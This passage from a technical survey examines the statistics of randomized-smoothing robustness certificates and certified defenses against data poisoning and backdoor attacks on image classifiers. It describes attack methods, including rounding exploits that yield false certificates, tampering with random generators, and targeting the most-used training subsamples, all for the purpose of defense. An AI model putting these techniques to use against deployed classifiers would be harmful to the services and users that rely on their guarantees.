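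Reusing the same noise patterns for every image is less harmful. The votes for each image are still independent of one another, so each certificate keeps its failure probability, and the expected number of false certificates among 500 images is still at most 0.5. But false certificates can now be concentrated in a few runs. In principle, one run in 500 could contain 250 of them and the other runs none. The correction for test-set accuracy assumes independent errors, so it no longer applies.

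Reused noise is dangerous if an attacker knows it in advance. Fixed noise patterns make the voting procedure an ordinary deterministic classifier, so the attacker can search for an input on which the votes from those patterns are wrong. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore require fresh noise for every query, unknown to the attacker. An operator who publishes a seed so that others can reproduce a certificate should do so only after the input is fixed.

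#### Choices made after seeing the votes

Using the same votes to pick the label and compute its bound can double the error probability. Park and colleagues do this in their standard smoothing baseline. At their α of 0.25, an input with two almost equally likely labels would get a certificate in about half of all runs.

Choosing the noise level σ separately for each input causes two problems. If an operator certifies an input at five values of σ, each with failure probability α, and keeps the largest radius, the error probability can be up to 5α. Choosing σ from pilot votes avoids this problem, but the certificate then covers only the smoothed classifier with that σ, and the system may choose a different σ at a perturbed input. Cohen and colleagues avoid this second problem by using the same σ for all inputs.

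Repeating the whole procedure until it succeeds raises the chance of a false certificate, much as repeatedly checking a growing count does. If each run on an input fails with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one false certificate is 9.5% after 100 runs and 63% after 1,000. An operator who reports only the best of k runs should therefore use α/k for each run.

Attackers can also rerun the procedure. A service that draws new noise for each submission gives them another chance at a failure every time, and they can choose inputs where the failure probability is highest. Storing the first result for each input prevents this for exact resubmissions but not for slightly altered ones. The service should therefore set α according to the number of queries it expects.

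#### Mistakes in the code

Confusing one-sided and two-sided intervals changes the failure probability by a factor of two at most, but a units mistake can do much more harm. Image classifiers usually standardize colour values by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. If the program adds noise after this step, a computed radius of 1.0 corresponds to only about 0.2 in the original colour values. Cohen and colleagues add the noise before standardizing, so their radii need no conversion. Clipping the image to the valid colour range is harmless if it happens after the noise is added, because it then counts as part of the base classifier.

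### Rounding and random generators

The Gaussian theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. When a program adds noise to a colour value, it rounds the sum, and the rounding depends on the original value. The last digits of the noisy image can carry information about the clean image that exact Gaussian noise would hide. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* used this effect to build classifiers that received false certificates even though the votes were counted correctly. More votes do not help, because the error comes from the noise rather than from estimating the vote shares.

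The proposed repair places inputs and noise on a common grid of values, so that the computer can add them without rounding, and draws the noise from a distribution suited to that grid. It takes about as long as the usual procedure and gives similar radii for ordinary networks. The known false certificates come from classifiers designed to exploit rounding, so they do not show that such errors are common in ordinary networks. But the standard guarantee is supposed to hold for every base classifier, including one from an untrusted supplier.

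An attacker could also target the random generator. Security researchers have shown that tampering with it can make a classifier look more or less robust than it is, using changes so small that standard randomness tests miss them. They propose stricter tests designed for randomized smoothing. An operator can also take random bits from a trusted cryptographic generator and check that the resulting noise has the intended distribution.

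### Replacing votes with a prediction

Three methods from 2026 avoid most of the network runs, but their failure probabilities mean something different from CERTIFY's. The table compares them.

| Method | What the failure probability covers | Reported cost per input |
|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | Each input, over the random votes | Usually 100,000 votes |
| Park and colleagues | The average over inputs like those used for calibration | 1 run instead of 10,000, after training |
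| Zargarbashi and colleagues | The average over such inputs, each with the worst perturbation up to r | 51 runs instead of 2,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Draws from an approximation of the network | 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8 on CIFAR-10 |

#### A predicted label probability

Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the label probabilities from the clean input. They then correct its predictions in three steps:

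1. For each input in a calibration set, count votes and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's chosen label, with failure probability β.
2. Subtract this bound from the surrogate's prediction to see how far the prediction exceeds it.
3. Choose an offset δ that is at least as large as this excess for slightly more than a fraction 1 − γ of the calibration inputs.

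For a new input, the surrogate predicts a probability q, and the system uses q − δ as the lower bound. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, this bound is valid with probability at least 1 − β − γ.

This failure probability is an average over inputs. The surrogate is deterministic, so a particular certificate is either always true or always false, and the average does not limit the error rate on a rare type of input. The average also includes inputs that get no certificate. If the allowed failure rate is 25% and half of all inputs receive a certificate, as many as half of those certificates could be false.

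The guarantee does not cover attacked inputs, because perturbed images do not follow the distribution of the calibration set and the surrogate is an ordinary network that an attacker can try to fool. A correct certificate for a clean image establishes that the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within the certified radius, but the surrogate may label some of those images differently.

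The main results use a total failure rate of 25%, and stricter rates require much larger offsets. Since q cannot exceed 1, the bound cannot exceed 1 − δ. The table gives the largest radius, in units of σ, that the reported offsets allow. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories and Tiny ImageNet has 200.

| Allowed failure rate | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
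| 10% | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.8 | none | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.3 | none | none |

Park and colleagues report that certified accuracy at radius zero stays within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing. But their tables list 33.91% for CIFAR-100 at every failure rate, including 1%, where the offset of 0.76 rules out any certificate. Their definition requires a bound above 1/2, so the figure at 1% should be zero. The column appears to report the accuracy of the surrogate's labels without checking for certificates, so it doesn't show how many certificates the method preserves.

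#### A calibrated test for one radius

Zargarbashi and colleagues also give an average guarantee, but theirs covers attacked inputs. Their test approves an input at a chosen radius r if the network's score for the label on one noisy copy is above a threshold. To set the threshold, they run ordinary smoothing on 200 to 500 unlabelled clean inputs. Only inputs that ordinary smoothing fails to certify can count as false approvals, so the threshold must be high enough that the test rarely approves them.

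The permitted rate of false approvals during calibration is lower than the final 5%, because an attacker can raise the approval rate. The Gaussian theorem limits how far, so the calibration rate must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for r = 0.14, 0.4% for r = 0.5 and 0.08% for r = 0.75. The calibration formula adds one false approval to the observed number, so with 500 calibration inputs the rate is never below 1/501, or 0.2%. The test therefore cannot approve anything at r = 0.75 unless the calibration set has at least about 1,200 inputs. A variant avoids this limit by drawing many votes for each calibration input. With 20,000 votes each, it approved 39% of ImageNet images at r = 0.75, compared with 60% for ordinary smoothing on the same network.

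The attacker may choose any perturbation up to r but not the original image. Over many calibration sets and images, the test approves an image and the attacker changes its label in at most 5% of all cases. At r = 0.14 the test approved 56% of images, so up to 9% of the approvals could be false under this limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that the rate can exceed 5% for a particular class or calibration set, and that a change in the kind of images invalidates the calibration.

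The label in the proof can also differ from the label in use. The proof requires a certificate that is sound for the returned label, but the system picks that label by simple majority over 50 of the 51 runs per image. Near a tie, the majority of 50 votes can easily differ from the smoothed classifier's label, and the system does not use PREDICT's test to catch this. Strictly, the 5% limit therefore applies to the smoothed classifier's label.

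#### Votes from an approximation

Lin and colleagues keep the Clopper–Pearson bound but change what it bounds. They run the network once, approximate it near the input by a linear function, and calculate how Gaussian noise would spread its outputs. They then replace the result with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little compute, and each sample counts as one vote for the label with the highest probability.

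These votes are independent and their count is binomial, so the bound is valid for the label's probability under the Dirichlet distribution. But the Gaussian theorem requires the label's probability under the network itself. Drawing more samples makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce the difference between the two probabilities.

The paper's error theorem bounds the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the distribution it replaces when the outputs vary little, but the bound contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the error of the linear approximation. That approximation assumes small noise, but on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a length of about 28, while the largest radius in the comparison is 1. The certified radius includes no allowance for the error from either the Dirichlet replacement or the linear approximation.

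The reported results suggest that the errors are large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, Lin and colleagues report that the new method has a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero, compared with 8.4% for ordinary smoothing. A certificate at radius zero still requires the correct label to win more than half of the votes. Ordinary smoothing checks this by counting 100,000 votes from the network, so for about 77% of the images the new method certifies a majority that the count does not confirm. At radius 1.0, where a certificate requires a label probability of at least 0.977, the new method certifies 75.2% of images and ordinary smoothing certifies none.

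The method cuts the time from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 for an ImageNet image, and from 691 seconds to 1.4 for a small network on a Raspberry Pi 4. But it gives no guarantee about the original network's smoothed classifier, either for a single input or on average. An operator could use it to choose which inputs to certify with real votes.

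## What changes when every vote requires training a model?

An attacker who cannot alter a model's inputs may be able to alter its training data, for example by uploading mislabelled pictures to a site where a company collects images. This is called data poisoning. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small pattern, called the trigger, to some training examples and later adds it to an input to get a chosen label.

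Randomized smoothing also works here if the operator treats training and prediction as a single procedure. The operator randomizes the training set, trains a model on the result and runs it on the test input. The label the model returns is one vote. The bounds L and U mean the same thing as before, but each vote requires a training run.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), training a small network on 200 CIFAR-10 images took 0.58 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, training 1,000 models takes about ten hours and training 100,000 takes about 40 days. Most papers therefore train about 1,000 models and reuse the same models for every test input.

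### Bagging

Bagging is an old method that trains many models on random subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed how to certify it. For each vote, the operator draws b examples at random, with replacement, from the M examples in the training set. If an attacker has modified r of the M examples, the fraction of subsamples that contain at least one of them is

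q = 1 − (1 − r/M)ᵇ.

In the worst case, every model trained on such a subsample switches its vote from A to B. A then loses q and B gains q, so A keeps its lead as long as

L − U > 2q.

Jia and colleagues prove that one cannot certify a larger number of poisoned examples from L and U alone. Insertions and deletions have slightly different formulas. In the experiments, certified accuracy was the same for attackers who could insert, delete and modify examples as for attackers who could only modify them.

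Suppose M is 60,000 (as for the MNIST benchmark of handwritten digits), b is 100, and all 1,000 models return the same label. The table gives the largest number of modified examples that each bound certifies, with U = 1 − L.

| Bound | L | Modified examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability known to be 1 | 1 | 414 |
| Clopper–Pearson, α | 0.9931 | 406 |
| Clopper–Pearson, α/10 | 0.9908 | 403 |
| Clopper–Pearson, α/100,000 | 0.9817 | 393 |
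| Hoeffding, α | 0.9412 | 348 |
| Hoeffding, α/100,000 | 0.9040 | 309 |

Dividing α by 10 covers ten classes for one test image. Jia and colleagues divide it by 100,000 to cover ten classes for each of 10,000 test images. Even a label probability of exactly 1 certifies only 414 modified examples, because with more than that, over half of the subsamples contain a modified example. The certificate therefore has a finite limit, as with uniform noise, and the certificate computed with Clopper–Pearson is within about 5% of it.

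The small number of votes weakens the certificate more when the models disagree. When only two labels get votes, certifying 100 modified examples requires a label probability above 0.654 for A. With 100,000 votes, a share of 65.8% would be enough. With 1,000 votes, A needs 70.1%, or 73.7% when α is divided by 100,000 (75.0% with Hoeffding's bound). An input with a label probability of 0.70 would thus almost always get this certificate from 100,000 votes, and almost never from 1,000 votes with the divided α.

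Jia and colleagues pick the leading label from the same votes that they use for the bounds. This is safe because they split α among all the classes, so all the bounds hold simultaneously, whichever label leads. The alternative is to pick the label from a separate pilot sample and compute only the two bounds that a certificate needs, but that would require training more models.

### Noise on the training data

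In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) randomize the training images, their labels and the test image. Each pixel or label keeps its value with probability 0.9 and otherwise changes to another value at random. The certificate covers attacks that change up to a certain total number of pixels and labels across the training set and the test image. With a training set of only 100 black-and-white digits, the method certified 36% of test images against two changes. The researchers conclude that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness against backdoors.

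*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) adds Gaussian noise to every training image. It treats the whole training set as one long input, so the Gaussian theorem gives a radius R within which the combined length of all changes to the set must stay. If the attacker adds a trigger of length d to each of r images, the combined length is d√r, so the certificate covers every r below (R/d)².

The number of poisoned images that can be certified depends on the square of the radius, which magnifies any loss from the interval. Suppose σ is 0.5, the trigger has length 0.2, and 1,000 models agree. The Clopper–Pearson bound certifies 37 poisoned images, and the Hoeffding bound only 15. Splitting α over 10,000 test images would reduce the 37 to 28, but Weber and colleagues do not mention such a split. They also describe the bounds for the top label and the runner-up as lower bounds, each at the full α. The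 runner-up needs an upper bound, and the two bounds should share α.

RAB's certificate shows that an image with the trigger gets the same label as it would from models trained on clean data. Adding the trigger could still change the label, since it could mislead clean models too. The experiments fine-tuned pretrained models on only 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, or 60 and 50 images respectively.

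Models trained on noisy images do poorly on clean ones, so Weber and colleagues also add noise to the test image. They compute this noise from a hash of the trained model's file, which makes it part of the base classifier, so the theorem applies unchanged. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, adding the noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines noise with bagging. If an attacker poisons 2% of MNIST, the full training set contains 1,200 poisoned images, but a subsample of 100 contains two on average. The noise then has to hide a combined change only about 1/24 as long. On the digits 1 and 7, RAB certifies nothing useful once more than 0.5% of the training set is poisoned, while the combined method certifies over 45% of test images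 at 2%.

The advantage over plain bagging depends on how far the attacker can change each example. On MNIST, it is large for changes of length 1 but almost disappears at length 2. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, with α = 0.001. They list the need to train thousands of models as a limitation.

### Federated models

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. A malicious client can falsify all of its examples and the updates it sends to the server, so a limit on the number of poisoned examples is of little use. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) counts malicious clients instead. For each vote, the server picks a random set of clients and trains a complete model with them. The certificate is the same as for bagging, except that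 q is the fraction of client sets that include a malicious client.

The MNIST experiment trained 500 models, each on ten of 1,000 clients. With α split over 10,000 test images, a unanimous vote can be certified against at most 60 malicious clients, which matches the reported drop in certified accuracy to zero at 61. The limit would be 66 if the label probability were known to be exactly 1, and 45 if the confidence interval came from Hoeffding's inequality.

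Cao and colleagues use the same votes to pick the label and to compute a single bound for it. When labels are nearly tied, this can double the failure probability, so the chance of at least one false certificate in the test set can be as high as 2α instead of the stated α. Halving each image's share of α fixes this and leaves the largest certificate at 60 clients.

When there are few clients, the server can train a model on every possible group of clients instead of sampling groups. A second experiment used smartphone data from 30 people and trained one model for each of the 435 possible pairs. The label probabilities are then exact, so the certificate has no failure probability.

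The table compares the four original designs. All use one-sided binomial bounds with α = 0.001, and all except RAB specify Clopper–Pearson.

| Design | Models | What the certificate limits | What α covers | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging (Jia and colleagues) | 1,000 | Poisoned examples | All test images together | 91.1% on MNIST with 100 poisoned examples |
| Random pixels and labels (Wang and colleagues) | 10,000 | Changed pixels and labels | One image, or all if the operator splits α | 36% on digits 1 and 7 with two changes |
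| RAB (Weber and colleagues) | 1,000, or 200 for ImageNette | Combined length of the changes | One image | 23% to 25% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a trigger of length 0.1 |
| Federated (Cao and colleagues) | 500 | Malicious clients | All test images together | 88% on MNIST with 20 malicious clients |

RAB's percentages count only images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinary model, so they are not comparable with the others.

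### One set of models for every test input

Using one set of models for every test input has the same effect as reusing noise patterns for every image. Each certificate keeps its failure probability, but the errors are no longer independent, so the correction for certified accuracy does not apply. If the random subsamples favour one label, they may favour it on many similar images, and one unlucky set of models can then produce many false certificates. Restoring independence by drawing 1,000 new models for each of 10,000 images would require training ten million models.

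Splitting α over the test images still works, because the union bound does not require independence. For unanimous votes, the split lowers the bagging certificate only from 403 examples to 393. An operator who can tolerate some false certificates can split α less. By Markov's inequality, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per image is enough to be 99.9% sure that at most 1% of the images have false certificates, whereas the full split would require 1 in 10 million.

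The operator of a deployed service does not know in advance how many inputs it will receive, but could allot α/(j(j + 1)) to the j-th input, as Voráček does for successive intervals. As with fixed noise patterns, though, no split of α protects against someone who can query the trained models and search for inputs on which they are unrepresentative.

The random subsamples also have to stay secret from any attacker. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 from 60,000 examples, each example appears in 1.7 subsamples on average, but the hundred most used appear in at least seven each. An attacker who knows the draws and poisons those hundred examples corrupts the training data of about half of the models, compared with 15% for a hundred examples chosen without knowing the draws. The certificate still holds for the ideal vote over all possible subsamples, but the 1,000 models in use could return a different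 label.

Certificates for single inputs are pessimistic in another way, because they assume the attacker can poison the data differently for each test image. A real attacker has to choose one poisoned training set for all of them. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) solve an integer optimization problem to compute how many predictions a single poisoned training set can change.

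### Fixed partitions instead of random subsamples

Levine and Feizi avoid confidence intervals by removing the randomness. A hash function assigns each training example to one of K partitions, based only on the example itself. The operator trains one model on each partition and predicts the label with the most votes. Inserting or deleting an example changes one partition and therefore at most one vote. If 900 of 1,200 models vote for A and 200 for B, closing the 700-vote gap takes at least 350 insertions or deletions, because each one narrows the gap by at most two votes.

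The certificate has no failure probability, covers every test input at once, and holds even if the attacker knows the hash function. It applies to the exact set of models the operator deploys. Training has to be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition and fix the random seed.

With this method, one can no longer choose the number of models and the amount of data per model separately. K models can certify at most K/2 insertions or deletions, and a larger K leaves each model with less data. The table shows the effect. The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images withstand.

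| Dataset | Partitions | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Whether partitions beat random subsamples depends on the attack. Levine and Feizi consider 200 flipped labels in a training set of 60,000, with 50 labels per model. If each flip falls in a different partition, the flips affect 16.7% of the partitions, compared with 15.4% of random subsamples. With two labels in contention, A therefore needs 66.7% of the votes from partitions. With random subsamples, A needs a probability of only 65.4%, but it must win 70% to 74% of the votes from 1,000 models to establish that probability. Partitions do better here because they need no allowance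 for sampling error.

The result reverses if the attacker can also change the images. A modified image can leave one partition and enter another, so it counts as a deletion and an insertion. The 200 modifications can therefore affect a third of the partitions, and A needs 83.3% of the votes. With bagging, A still needs at most about 74%.

If the attacker can change only labels, each model can safely learn from all the images and use only its own partition's labels. With 1,000 partitions, this variant's vote was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10, and its median certificate covered 392 flipped labels.

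Later work relaxes other limits of the method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each example contribute to several models in a fixed pattern. In *FLCert*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) divide federated clients into groups and train one model per group. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) also certifies the individual models against flipped labels, so a single flip no longer has to count as a lost vote.

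Partitions also combine well with noise on the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies a vote in which each draw picks one of the partition models at random and runs it on a fresh noisy copy of the input. Suppose A has a label probability of 0.95 and the attacker can corrupt 10 of 100 models. In the worst case, those ten had always voted for A and now never do. The other 90 models still contribute 0.85 to A's probability, out of a possible 0.90. A therefore keeps its majority for every change to the test input shorter than 1.45σ, compared with 1.64σ without poisoning.

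The label probability still has to be estimated, but the operator trains the 100 models only once and can then draw 100,000 votes from them with the usual computation for running a network. The same paper also certifies DP-SGD, a training method that adds noise at every step and again requires a separate trained model for each vote.
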